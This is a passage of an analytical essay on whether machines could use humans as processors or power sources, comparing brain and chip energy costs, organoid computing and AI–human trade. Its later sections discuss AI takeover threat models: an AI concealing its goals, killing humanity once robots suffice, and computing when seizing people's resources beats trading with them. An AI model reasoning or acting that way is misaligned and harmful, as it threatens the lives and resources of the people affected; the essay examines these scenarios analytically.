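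Brains make up for the slowness of neurons by doing many things at once. If a neuron needs 5 to 10 milliseconds to gather its inputs and respond, a person who recognises an object in half a second has time for only 50 to 100 steps in a row, though billions of cells may take part in each step. This works well for vision but badly for any calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before, and adding more brains doesn't shorten the sequence.

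In Gaiman's "Goliath", ten years of the narrator's life pass in 37 minutes, a speed-up of about 142,000 times. A neuron that normally fires once a second would have to fire 142,000 times a second, over a hundred times the rate its spikes allow. If its energy use rose in proportion, the brain would need 2.8 megawatts and boil almost immediately.

A brain can't be sped up much. Jiang points out that mammalian brains grew several thousandfold in volume during evolution, yet their main rhythms hardly changed. One proposed explanation is that the brain has to keep time with muscles, whose proteins work at much the same speed in all mammals. A brain without a body might escape that constraint, but each spike would still take a millisecond.

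### Loading, repeating and copying a program

An operator can load a different AI model onto a chip by copying new weights into its memory. A brain's weights are the strengths of its synapses, and nobody knows how to set 10¹⁴ or more of them to chosen values. An electrode stimulates whatever cells are near its tip. Whether and how the synapses then change depends on their chemistry and the activity of the cells they connect.

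Jiang considers what it would take to transfer a pianist's skill by stimulating another person's brain. The pattern of activity would have to fit the second person's hands, muscles, sense of touch and habits of correcting errors, all of which differ from the pianist's. Jiang concludes that stimulation might speed up learning but could not replace practice. Jiang limits the argument to physical skills and leaves open whether a future interface could write facts into a brain.

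For now, the machines would have to teach their captives through the senses. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who memorised 10 bits per second for 100 years without sleeping would take in less than 4 gigabytes. The largest AI chip in Olin-Ammentorp's survey has 288 gigabytes of memory, which would take about 7,300 years to fill at that rate.

This comparison is a little unfair to people, who don't learn by storing files. As Jiang notes, a few words can convey a lot when speaker and listener already share a language and a background, so a short instruction can set a trained mind to work on a hard problem. But building that background takes years of upbringing, and a captive who follows instructions is working as an employee does, while the machines would have no control over how the brain uses its individual operations.

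Repeatability is a smaller problem. Unlike a chip, a brain does not respond identically each time it receives the same input. Some of this variation comes from noise, but Zheng and Meister argue that neurons are more precise than people often assume. A fibre in the optic nerve can signal the timing of an event to within a millisecond, and a single neuron in a monkey's cortex can distinguish two images as accurately as the monkey does. The larger difficulty is that the brain keeps learning, so its response tomorrow may differ from its response today. The machines could tolerate this in image recognition, where an occasional error does little harm, but not in a long calculation, where one wrong digit spoils the result.

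The most serious weakness may be that a brain's training can't be copied. Once engineers have trained an AI model, they can put it on a million chips just by copying the files. The machines would have to teach each human brain separately, and its training would be lost when it died.

### Linking brains together

The machines in "Goliath" wire two hundred thousand people in parallel. Roughly 200 million fibres connect the two halves of a single human brain. If each fibre carries one spike a second at about two bits per spike, the halves pass each other 400 million bits per second, at least ten million times as much as two people exchange in conversation. Joining separate brains this closely would take a comparable number of connections, each attached to a suitable cell. The brains would then have to learn to use one another's signals, because no two brains are wired the same way.

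The simulated world would also compete with the machines' work for the brain's capacity. Zheng and Meister report that thinking appears to be strictly serial. People who face two tasks at once delay the second, and even chess grandmasters consider moves one at a time. A captive busy with a simulated day at the office would have little attention left for the machines' problems. Gaiman's machines leave people a small part of their brains for dreaming, but a convincing life would require vision, language and planning, which would occupy many of the regions most useful to the machines.

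### Eight billion brains

Suppose the machines captured eight billion people, and each brain performed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the middle of Carlsmith's range of estimates. Together, the brains would perform 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers by that of NVIDIA's H100, which performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* allows a rough estimate of the world total. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026. If that was 25% of all new AI chips, the world added 8 million H100-equivalents in three months. Total capacity has been growing 2.6 times a year, so three months' additions make up about a fifth of the total, which would then be around 40 million H100-equivalents, or 8 × 10²² operations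 per second. The 25% share is an assumption, but halving or doubling it would change the total only by a factor of two.

On paper, humanity has roughly a hundred times the computing power of all the AI chips in the world. The ratio depends heavily on the estimate for a single brain. At 10¹³ FLOP/s per brain, humanity and the chips are about equal, and at 10¹⁷, humanity has around 10,000 times as much computing power. If the chips' total computing power keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 each year, it will close a hundredfold gap in about five years.

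Very little of a brain's nominal capacity is usable. At 10 bits per second each, eight billion people produce 80 billion bits per second. Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* puts a high-quality YouTube stream at roughly 8 million bits per second, so all of humanity's output would fit into 10,000 video streams. One H100 can exchange data with neighboring chips at 90 times humanity's combined rate.

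A low output rate doesn't always matter. A computer searching for the key to a code might run for a year and return a single number. But the machines would have to get the brains to carry out the search, and people are bad at long, exact calculations. If everyone on Earth multiplied a pair of four-digit numbers in their head once a minute, they would complete 133 million multiplications per second, many of them wrong, while an ordinary laptop does billions per second.

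People would do much better at work that draws on what they already know, such as judging an argument or comforting a child. The figure of 8 × 10²⁴ is irrelevant to such work, because the machines would be using people's skills without access to the underlying operations.

### Living neurons without the person

The processor idea looks stronger if the machines keep only the neurons. Researchers already grow neurons on chips and connect them to computers.

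In the best-known experiment, DishBrain, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues connected human or rodent neurons to a version of the arcade game Pong (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022). They grew the neurons on an array of electrodes. *Playing Brains* (2023), an ethics paper about the experiment, puts the number of cells at about a million. Electrodes in one region signalled the ball's position, and activity in another region moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable stimulus when the paddle hit the ball and an irregular one when it missed. The researchers expected the cells to change their activity in whatever way made their input more predictable, which would mean hitting the ball more often.

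Kagan and colleagues reported apparent learning within five minutes, which the control cultures didn't show. The cells still missed often. Much of the controversy concerned the word "sentience" in the title, which the team used narrowly to mean adapting in response to sensory input. In 2023 a group of neuroscientists objected in the journal *Neuron* that the results supported neither this word nor "intelligence" in any ordinary sense. Their objection is fair, but it barely affects whether neurons are useful for computing, since a processor doesn't need to be sentient.

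Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues later compared the DishBrain cultures with artificial networks that learn by trial and error in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025). The cultures improved more than the networks when both had the same small amount of practice.

Cortical Labs, the Australian company behind DishBrain, now sells the CL1, a machine that keeps neurons alive on a chip. TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* reported early in 2026 on a demonstration in which the neurons controlled the player's character in Doom while an ordinary computer ran the game. On its website, Cortical Labs advertises the CL1 as the first "code deployable biological computer" and says its neurons need minimal energy and training data to master complex tasks.

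In a much more careful test, researchers at Cortical Labs and Honda had 26 cultures, each plated with 100,000 or 200,000 neurons, steer a simulated creature towards food on a six-by-six grid (Zhou, Tanneberg et al., 2026, *Embodied Neurocomputation*). At every step, the culture received electrical pulses whose frequency indicated whether the smell of food was strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind. Three other regions of the chip stood for turning left, moving forward and turning right, and the creature made the move assigned to the most active region.

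A computer program could play this game well with three rules, but finding a way to present it to neurons was hard. The team tried 1,296 combinations of pulse settings over 4,000 hours and found 12 that consistently led to learning. With the best settings, the cultures chose the correct action 39% of the time in the first round and 53% in the fifth, where guessing would give 33%. Dishes with no cells scored about 9%, and the improvement vanished when the researchers shuffled which region stood for which action, so the neurons were learning, though not very much.

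Zhou and colleagues also trained a small artificial network on the same task. After the same number of steps, the cultures scored 18% higher than the network in one version of the experiment and 25% higher in the other. The network needed at least four times as many rounds to catch up.

Comparing learning by the number of steps favours the neurons, because a computer can take steps much faster. At the best settings, each step took the cultures 2 to 4 seconds, and the feedback afterwards could take twice as long as the step, so 150 steps lasted up to half an hour. A laptop could run the artificial network, which had only eight units in its hidden layer, through 1,000 rounds within minutes. With that much practice, the network reached about 75% of the maximum score. Learning from few examples is valuable when examples are hard to get, as they may be for a robot in the real world, but much less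 valuable when the machines can simulate the task.

### The latest systems

Cortical Labs has moved towards robots and larger groups of neurons. *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* (Nield, 2026) describes a walking robot controlled by cultured neurons. *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports on HIVE, a system that links 15 CL1 units. The linked units divided tasks among themselves and completed them more accurately and efficiently. At 200,000 neurons per unit, HIVE has about 3 million neurons, or one for every 29,000 in a human brain.

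The company has also begun putting its machines in data centres. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) reports that a rack of 20 units began running at the National University of Singapore's medical school in August, and that a site in Melbourne already runs 120. The neurons live for up to six months. Zhou and colleagues let theirs mature on the chip for 60 days before testing them, so maturing may take a third of that time.

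IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) reports 16 million neurons in the Singapore rack, but 20 units of 200,000 neurons each would hold only 4 million. A total of 16 million would require 800,000 neurons per unit. TechSpot gives that number for the 2022 Pong experiment, so someone may have multiplied by it by mistake.

FinalSpark, a Swiss company, uses brain organoids, which are small balls of neural tissue grown from stem cells. Its system holds 16 at a time, each with around 10,000 neurons, and researchers can run experiments on them over the internet. The company reported in 2024 that it had used more than 1,000 organoids in three years and could keep some alive for over 100 days. It can reward them with electrical pulses or with dopamine, a chemical that brains use in learning. FinalSpark has mostly offered a platform for research on training organoids,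 and it has no trained product comparable to a commercial chip.

Some groups avoid programming neurons by using reservoir computing. They feed signals into living tissue, record its complicated response, and train an ordinary computer program to extract the answer from the recording. In 2023, a team at Indiana University used a human brain organoid this way to tell speakers apart by their vowels, and got about 78% right. Researchers don't have to choose the tissue's synaptic weights, but the ordinary program has to do part of the computation, and many other physical systems with a complicated response can replace the tissue.

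### Power, with the life support included

Supporters of biological computing usually emphasise how little energy neurons use. Nexithon Technologies notes that no published benchmark supports Cortical Labs' energy claim, but Zhou and colleagues did publish power measurements for 67 CL1 units over two days, with a median of 22.7 W each. This figure covers the equipment that maintains the cells and communicates with them, but not making the nutrient fluid or the work of the people who change it.

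A CL1 therefore uses slightly more power than a human brain, which has 430,000 times as many neurons. Matching the brain's 86 billion neurons would take 430,000 units, which would draw about 9.8 megawatts and cost $15 billion at the price TechSpot gives. If a CL1's 200,000 neurons each use as much energy as a neuron in a brain, together they need about 50 microwatts, and nearly all of the unit's 22.7 W goes to the equipment around them.

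Zhou and colleagues object to comparing neurons with chips in FLOPs, and they expect fair benchmarks to be possible only once scientists better understand how neurons process information. A rough count of synaptic signals is still informative. If cultured neurons each had as many synapses as neurons in a brain and fired 0.7 times a second, a CL1 would perform 7 million to 70 million synaptic operations per joule. NVIDIA's Rubin chip can perform 3.6 trillion multiply-adds per joule at its peak, including data-centre overheads, which is at least 50,000 times as many.

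Zhou and colleagues mention that a workstation with a graphics chip uses around 600 W. But such a workstation could do far more than steer a creature around a grid, and the eight-unit network they trained for comparison would run on a microcontroller that uses a fraction of a watt.

These figures describe an early laboratory product, and the overhead per neuron should fall a lot as cultures grow, because one pump and one heater could serve far more than 200,000 cells. In a human body, the other organs use four times as much power as the brain, and a mature tissue factory might need proportionally less overhead than that. But thick tissue would also need something like blood vessels to bring oxygen to the cells inside.

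### What a machine would grow instead

If neural tissue were a good processor, the machines would have strong reasons to grow it in tanks. They could supply oxygen and sugar without maintaining legs, a gut or an immune system. They could make a piece of tissue too large for any skull, put electrodes throughout it as it grew, and replace a failed part without losing the rest.

The machines could also change the design. Zhou and colleagues varied the mixture of cell types, and moved the input region to the centre when uneven cell coverage caused trouble with their first electrode layout. Machines with two centuries to experiment could go much further and alter the genes that determine how neurons grow, fire and learn. The result might soon have little in common with a human brain. It might not start from human cells either, since some of the neurons that learned Pong came from mice.

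Jiang stresses that brains evolved to control bodies and that perception, planning and action develop together. DishBrain's cultures, too, learned only when their actions affected what they sensed. Defenders of the film's premise could therefore reply, with some justification, that a brain stays healthy, or develops its full abilities, only if it lives as a person in a world. But DishBrain's cultures needed only a game of Pong, and Zhou and colleagues used a grid with 36 squares. The machines could give each piece of tissue a world made up of the task they wanted it to perform, which would take far less computation to simulate than the whole world of 1999.

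The reply is stronger for abilities like scientific reasoning, which nobody has produced in neurons grown in a dish. Perhaps human neurons acquire such abilities only through something close to a human childhood. The machines would then have to raise people to get these abilities, and would still receive the results only as fast as people can speak.

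## The cost of raising and keeping a human

A machine intelligence that used people for their skills would have to raise them from infancy, and one that used them for heat would have to feed them until they died. A fair comparison with a reactor or a chip therefore has to include upkeep, meaning everything needed to raise, feed, house, repair and replace a person or a machine, beyond the energy of the task itself. A captive who lived to 70 on 2,000 kilocalories a day would consume food energy at an average rate of 97 W.

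### A day's supplies

Space agencies carefully track what a body needs because they have to launch every kilogram of supplies. *Astronaut Mass Balance for Long Duration Missions* (Ewert and Stromgren, 2019) gives planning figures for an 82-kilogram astronaut who exercises for 90 minutes a day.

| Taken in | Kilograms a day | Given off | Kilograms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 0.89 | Carbon dioxide | 1.08 |
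| Food | 1.56 | Water in breath and sweat | 3.04 |
| Water, including water added to food | 3.29 | Urine | 1.46 |
| | | Faeces and small losses | 0.16 |

A captive lying still would sweat less and need only about 0.6 kilograms of oxygen a day. The surroundings also have to stay within narrow limits. NASA's *Environmental Control & Life Support System (ECLSS)* (2023) sets a cabin temperature of 18 to 27 °C and caps carbon dioxide at about 0.4% of normal air pressure.

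Oxygen takes almost no extra energy to supply on Earth, because crops release about as much of it as people use to metabolize them. A sealed station has to make its own, and splitting enough water to get 0.6 kilograms of oxygen takes at least 9 megajoules, more than the 8.4 megajoules in the captive's food.

Keeping people in a closed space also takes a lot of machinery. Chen, Reuland and colleagues (2025) describe in *Unveiling the System-of-Systems Complexity in Regenerative ECLSS* how the International Space Station turns urine back into drinking water. A spinning drum distils the urine at low pressure, filters and a heated catalyst clean the distilled water, and a membrane recovers more water from the leftover brine. The station recovers about 98% of its water this way, but a blocked toilet can disrupt the water supply, the air and the temperature control together. One of the station's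 three toilets was out of use when they wrote.

Engineers also had to change the acid used to treat urine in the American part of the station because calcium sulfate was forming solid deposits. Bones that carry no load lose calcium, much of it through urine, so pods of motionless people might well clog in the same way. Machines on a planet could at least throw the waste away and pump in fresh water.

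### The energy behind the food

A modern food system uses far more energy than its food contains. *Estimating energy consumption and GHG emissions in the U.S. food supply chain* (Armstrong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) puts the American system's energy use in 2016 at about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ joules, or 64 megajoules per person per day. An average American eats about 10.5 megajoules a day, so the system uses roughly six joules for each joule eaten. Farming accounts for 31% of the energy, and home and restaurant kitchens use about as much.

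The University of Michigan's *U.S. Food Systems* (2026) gives a ratio of 13 to one. Armstrong and colleagues left out steps such as making packaging and farm equipment, which probably explains part of the gap. Waste also raises the ratio, since Americans lose 30–40% of their food supply.

Machines that pumped paste through tubes would need no supermarkets or ovens, so their energy costs would come from farming and food processing. *Energy input and food output* (Rasul, Bruckner and colleagues, 2024) covers only these two stages and finds that the world gets 0.91 joules of food for each joule of fuel and other outside energy, which means spending 1.1 joules per joule of food. Livestock products take 60% of this energy and supply less than a fifth of the calories, so a captive who ate only plants would need about half a joule per joule of food.

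None of these ratios includes the light needed to grow food. Under the film's blackened sky, lamps would have to replace sunlight, using about 20 joules of electricity for each joule of food.

### Growing up, sleeping and wearing out

A captive needs about 61 gigajoules (GJ, or billion joules) of food to reach the age of 20. This estimate is slightly too high because small children eat less than adults. Children give off heat from birth, so the wait for them to grow up hardly matters if the machines use humans for power, but it matters a great deal if they need trained minds. If everyone lived to 70, two captives in every seven would be under 20. A captive who died at 30 would have spent two-thirds of their life growing up.

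Adults also spend a third of their time asleep, and unlike idle chips, they can't be switched off to save power. In Ewert and Stromgren's figures, a sleeping astronaut uses 88 W, nearly two-thirds of the 139 W used when awake and not exercising.

The astronaut exercises for 90 minutes a day to prevent muscle and bone loss. This uses an extra 2.2 megajoules a day, which requires about a fifth more food. The people in the film's pods get no exercise, and the crew has to rebuild Neo's wasted muscles after freeing him. Machines that needed only the brain might accept this wasting, since a smaller body needs less food. But lying still for years also causes blood clots and lung infections, which can kill.

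Feeding the dead to the living could also spread disease. Kuru, a fatal brain disease, spread among the Fore people of Papua New Guinea because they ate their dead. A similar disease would be especially damaging if the machines used human brains as processors.

### Running the simulation

A gaming computer uses roughly 300 W to produce one player's view of a virtual world. A captive would need at least such a view, along with touch, smell, taste and a body that responds convincingly, although captives could share a simulation of the weather and the streets. On today's hardware, the simulation would use about fifty times the 6 W that a perfect heat engine could produce from the captive's body heat in a 20 °C room.

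Better chips could cut the 300 W to about 2 W, since Ho and colleagues' limit for conventional chips allows about a 145-fold improvement over Rubin in 16-bit arithmetic. Even then, the machines would gain electricity only if the pumps and everything else in the pod ran on less than 4 W, and that is before counting the food.

Machines that used people only for heat could keep them unconscious and avoid running the simulation. Using brains as processors would require the simulation, because an unconscious brain does little useful thinking.

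### A lifetime in joules

The table adds up the captive's upkeep, using the 2 W simulation and the world average for food production. The 50 W for the pod's pumps, filters, heating and monitoring is a guess.

| Item | Energy over 70 years |
|---|---|
| Food from birth to age 20 | 61 GJ |
| Food from age 20 to 70 | 153 GJ |
| Growing and processing the food | 235 GJ |
| Running the pod at 50 W | 110 GJ |
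| Simulated world at 2 W | 4 GJ |
| **Total** | **563 GJ** |

The energy in the food belongs in the total because the machines could burn the food instead. If the simulation used 300 W, the total would rise to about 1,200 GJ. A plant-only diet would save a little over 100 GJ.

A perfect heat engine would return about 12 GJ of electricity over the captive's life, or 2% of the total energy spent. If the machines used the captive for computation instead, the brain would be available during the waking hours of adult life, when it consumes 21 GJ, a tenth of the energy in the food and 4% of the total. That figure assumes that the captive is never ill, works during every waking hour and needs none of that time for the simulated life.

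### The same account for a rack of chips

*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) gives unusually complete figures for part of Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer. That part has 1,456 H100 chips in 14 racks. The supercomputer's operators estimate from 273 days of measurements that it uses 10,299 megawatt-hours a year, including cooling. This averages 84 kilowatts per rack, or about 807 watts per chip, including each chip's share of the supporting equipment.

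A computer rack gives off as much heat as 840 resting people. The cooling water leaves at 36 °C, close to body temperature, and some of the heat warms nearby buildings. A machine intelligence that needed lukewarm heat could take it from its own computers.

The energy used in manufacture is harder to find, because most studies report carbon emissions instead. Léobet and colleagues attribute 2,169 tonnes of carbon dioxide to making the equipment, or about 1.5 tonnes per chip. The H100 itself accounts for 164 kilograms of that 1.5 tonnes, and the servers, storage, cooling and power supply account for the rest. If all the emissions came from electricity generated at half a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, a plausible figure for a grid that relies heavily on fossil fuels, manufacture would take about 11 GJ per chip, compared with 153 GJ for six years of operation.

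Another H100 cluster gives a similar result. *Green500* (2026) estimates 23 grams of emissions from manufacture for each hour that a chip runs, compared with 40 grams from the electricity it uses where electricity is clean, and up to 500 grams where it is dirty. Where the electricity is about as dirty as that used to make the chips, the ratio of emissions roughly matches the ratio of energy, so manufacture would take about 5% as much energy as use.

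| Item | Energy for one rack over six years |
|---|---|
| Manufacture | 1,100 GJ |
| Electricity used by the AI chips | 7,600 GJ |
| Electricity used by other equipment and cooling | 8,300 GJ |
| **Total** | **17,000 GJ** |

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) gives the overhead as 2.09 watts for every watt used by the AI chips. On that basis, 45% of the rack's lifetime energy reaches the chips, or around 40% after allowing for idle time. The comparable figure for the captive was 4%.

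The rack wears out much sooner than a person. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* assumes that a chip lasts four years, *Green500* assumes six, and Léobet and colleagues assume six years of heavy use and four of lighter work. Covering a 50-year working life would take eight sets of chips. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) finds that the emissions from making each card have risen since 2013, as cards have gained larger processors and more memory.

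Replacing chips has a benefit, though, because each new set does more work per joule. At the historical rate of 40% a year, chip efficiency improves more than sevenfold in six years. *Sustainability Assessment of Future Accelerators* (2025) concludes that frequent upgrades save energy even after counting the energy used to make the new chips. Replacing a dead captive with a newborn brings no comparable gain, because their brains are much the same.

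Including upkeep removes most of the brain's lead in operations per joule. Dividing a lifetime's useful operations by 563 GJ lowers the brain's figure, by Olin-Ammentorp's count, from 0.7–7 trillion operations per joule to 0.13–1.3 trillion. Rubin performs 0.7–1.4 trillion per joule at 40% of its peak speed, and counting the energy used to manufacture it would probably lower this by less than a tenth. A higher estimate of the brain's computing rate could still put the brain ahead.

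A joule of food and a joule of electricity take different amounts of fuel or sunlight to produce. A power plant turns only about 35% of its fuel's energy into electricity, so if both the food and the electricity come from fuel, the comparison understates the chip's relative energy use by up to a factor of three. If both come from sunlight, it greatly understates the brain's, because a solar panel produces about 40 times as much energy in electricity as a field of the same size produces in food.

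### Training a person and training a model

Olin-Ammentorp estimates that 25 years of human life uses about as much energy as training an AI model with 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that include its weights. A person using 100 W for 25 years consumes 79 GJ, or 22 megawatt-hours. He counts the whole body because people learn by moving around and gathering information. His figures for AI models come from public data on their size, training time and energy use.

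The number of parameters alone doesn't determine how much energy a model needs. A common approximation for the arithmetic is

training FLOPs = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs. H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, with Jean Zay's overheads, could do this using about 7.5 megawatt-hours, a third of Olin-Ammentorp's figure. Training the same model on 10 trillion tokens would take 50 times as much energy.

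Lucie, the French model that Léobet and colleagues studied, is small by current standards, with 7 billion parameters. Training it on about 2.3 trillion tokens took 574,564 chip-hours and about 520 megawatt-hours, or 24 times the 79 GJ that 25 years of human life takes. People learn a great deal on little energy, even though most of that 79 GJ goes to keeping them alive and growing.

But the comparison doesn't show that a person and a 10-billion-parameter model have equal abilities. It also leaves out the energy used to produce the person's food and the work of parents and teachers.

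Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar comparison in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, when an interviewer asked about AI's energy use. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, citing 20 years of food and the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*). He argued that the fair test was to compare the energy a trained AI and a trained human use to answer a question, and that AI had probably caught up by that measure.

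The remark drew criticism from technology executives and environmental advocates. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026) quotes Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the software company Zoho, who did not want to see technology equated with human beings. Comparing energy use can't resolve his moral objection.

Altman's accounting also has a practical problem. People eat whether or not anyone builds a data centre, so AI's electricity use usually adds to the energy they consume as food. Evolution also counts on the AI side, since language models learned from text that people wrote. His accounting would fit the pods better, because machines that raised people solely for their output would have to count the whole upbringing as energy spent on that output.

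The machines would also have to spend this energy again on every child. Raising eight billion people to the age of 20 takes about 4.9 × 10²⁰ joules of food, four-fifths of the energy the world now uses in a year. A model needs to be trained only once, however many copies are made. After 31 copies, Lucie's training energy per copy falls below the 61 GJ needed to raise one person. A model that took 100 gigawatt-hours to train would need about 6,000 copies, a small number for a civilisation that could otherwise farm billions of people. Each copy still needs a chip to run on, but a chip doesn't need 20 years of growth before it can be used.

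### Where bodies are cheaper

A body does much of its own maintenance. Cuts and broken bones heal, and the immune system fights off most infections, all on the food that powers the rest of the body. People can also reproduce without a factory. A chip can't repair itself in this way, and making a new one takes specialised equipment that only a few companies know how to build. Making even an 8-inch wafer, an older size of the silicon disc from which factories cut chips, takes 361 kilowatt-hours of energy and 2.58 cubic metres of water, according to *Sustainability Assessment of Future Accelerators*. A captive would get the same amount of energy from five months of food.

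People can also live on local plants and animals with very little outside energy. Rasul and colleagues find that West Africa gets 2.7 joules of food for every joule of fuel and other outside energy, almost six times the ratio in Western Asia. In a humid forest far from any workshop, a robot would need sealed joints, spare parts and a reliable power supply, while a person might need only a few tools. If a war destroyed the chip factories, most data centres would run out of working chips within a decade or so, but a human population with farmland could carry on.

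Human reproduction needs no factories, but it is slow. A population that doubles every 25 years grows by less than 3% a year, whereas the world's AI computing capacity has been growing 2.6-fold a year. Bodies therefore have the advantage mainly where there are no factories or supplies can't get through, and where the work can wait for children to grow up.

People living outside pods do much of their own upkeep. They find food, wash, exercise, nurse the sick and bring up children. If the machines sealed them in pods, pumps and robots would have to do all of this. Machines that had a use for human bodies would do better to leave people outside and put them to work.

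## Would machines keep people as workers or trading partners?

A machine intelligence might have good reason to buy work from people living outside pods, because today's AI couldn't run for long without people. Writers generally accept this dependence but disagree about how long it would last and whether people would still be worth paying once it ended.

### What AI still needs people for

In 2022 Yudkowsky warned that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everybody on Earth falling over dead "within the same second". AI Impacts replies that an AI that did this to a society like ours would probably doom itself too. People run and repair the grid that powers data centres, and they run the factories that make its spare parts. AI chips also wear out, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Only a few companies, in different parts of the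 world, can do each step. Much of the know-how exists only in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

Without people, the power would probably fail long before the chips wore out. Solar panels and dams might run unattended for a while, but a coal plant with no deliveries would run out of coal within months, and nobody would repair a damaged transmission line.

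An AI might work out how to do all these jobs itself, but AI Impacts argues that the AI couldn't be confident of success without practice, and that people would notice it running its own chip factory much more easily than lying about its goals. The AI could also persuade or force skilled workers to carry on until it had learned their jobs, but this would be hard to do all at once because they are spread across many countries. This reasoning applies only to an AI with long-term goals, since no other kind has reason to care whether its hardware works in ten years. But an AI without such goals would also have less reason to kill everyone.

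A reader commented that the post overlooks obvious partial solutions because it never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side, and that seems right. The AI wouldn't have to win over the world's chip engineers, because they already work for wages. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his 2026 book, the biophysicist Gregory Stock points out that people are already building power stations, chip factories and mines for AI, and that countries compete to do it.

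Stock also describes how the dependence could reverse. In his story, people hand their factories, transport and commerce to AI and robots over a century, and forget how to live without them. The AI then switches everything off without warning, 95% of the population dies within months, and the machines restart in a nearly undamaged world. Stock doesn't expect this to happen, and even in his story the AI waits until robots can do everything that people now do. Dependence is a strong argument against an early massacre, but it protects people only until robots can do their work.

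### Robots and hired people in 2026

Robots have begun to do paid housework. Broderick (2026) reports in *A startup in California is renting out humanoid robots* that Tau Robotics charges $30 an hour for machines that vacuum floors, wipe kitchen counters and take out the rubbish. We can't tell from the hourly price how much a robot gets done in an hour, or whether the company makes money.

Skilled trades are harder to automate, and companies are paying to record them. HUMXN (2026), which collects training data for AI and robots, offers qualifying homeowners in Minneapolis, Chicago and Miami free plumbing, electrical work, and heating and cooling repairs. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities*, wearable sensors record video of the repairs. *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* (Komando, 2026) describes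 a staffing app, usually known for line cooks, that pays people to wear a camera while doing tasks, because robots can't learn hand movements from the internet.

These companies would have little reason to pay for a plumber's visit if robots could already do plumbing. But the recordings of the plumber's work help train a replacement. Once one robot has learned a skill from them, its maker can copy that skill to all the others.

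AI agents can also hire people directly through RentAHuman, an online marketplace that suggests tasks such as inspecting a storefront or collecting a package. *RentAHuman.ai* (Pereira, 2026) presents the site as a reversal of the usual automation debate. The site advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but these are people who have offered to work, and human customers can post tasks too, so the figure is weak evidence of how much work AI agents buy. Still, an AI with money can now have people do physical work for it without owning a robot or capturing anyone, and it can stop paying when the job is finished.

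### Comparative advantage

Economists have a standard reason to expect that people would keep some work even if machines became better at everything. By the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at every task. Lewis (2026), in *AI Job Loss and the Limits of Comparative Advantage*, notes that for two centuries people have used this argument to counter fears of automation.

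The principle works because time and energy are limited, so making more of one thing means making less of another. Someone who is worse than everyone at everything is still less bad at some tasks than at others. *Plentiful, High Paying Jobs in the Age of AI* gives the example of a person whose least bad skill is drawing portraits. Drawing portraits is that person's comparative advantage, even though everyone else does it better.

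*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a short post about trade with powerful AIs, measures the cost of each product in joules.

| | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to make a hamburger | 10,000 J | 5 J |
| Energy to make a cat video | 10,000 J | 20 J |

Suppose an AI is 2,000 times as energy-efficient as a person at making hamburgers and 500 times as efficient at making videos. The person wants two hamburgers and the AI wants a video. Working alone, the person uses 20,000 J and the AI uses 20 J. If the person makes the video and trades it to the AI for two hamburgers, the person uses 10,000 J and the AI uses 10 J, so each saves half the energy.

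Trade helps the AI and the person because they give up different amounts of one product to make the other. The AI could make four hamburgers with the energy it needs for one video, while the person could make only one hamburger with the energy they need for a video. Both gain if the person sells videos to the AI at any price between one and four hamburgers each.

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, gives the example of two countries that make hot dogs and buns. Trade saves the more productive country one hour of work in 26 and the less productive country five hours in 50. Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic but denies that such gains would protect people from a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task.

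### When taking pays better than trading

The example assumes that the AI can't take the person's 10,000 J. If it could take and use that energy, it could make 500 videos with what the person spends on one. Trading for that one video saved the AI only 10 J, so taking the energy would be worth a thousand times as much to it.

Trying to take the person's energy could be worthwhile for the AI even if the attempt would probably fail. If the person makes 100 videos a day, trade saves the AI 1,000 J a day, enough for 50 more videos. Taking the person's million joules would give it enough for 50,000. If a failed attempt lost the AI only that day's trade, it would gain on average from trying at any chance of success above one in 1,000. The post gives a threshold of one in 50,000, which seems to ignore the lost trade. The threshold would be higher if people could punish a failed attempt, and lower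 if success gave the AI the person's energy for many years.

Trade is the better choice for the machine as long as

gain from trade > value of the person's resources to the machine − cost of taking and converting them

The numbers in the example are invented, but the figures for land are realistic enough for a rough estimate. Solar panels on a field that grows a worker's 10 MJ of food a day would produce about 40 times as much energy, or 400 MJ of electricity a day. If a humanoid robot draws 500 W, it uses 43 MJ in 24 hours, so the field could power nine robots around the clock. Together they would work 27 eight-hour shifts a day, compared with one for the person.

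For a machine that was short of land, an hour of the person's work would therefore have to be worth about 27 hours of a robot's. Including the cost of building the robots, panels and batteries would lower that figure, perhaps by a lot. A good plumber would easily pass this test today because robots can't yet do the job, but someone who vacuums floors might not.

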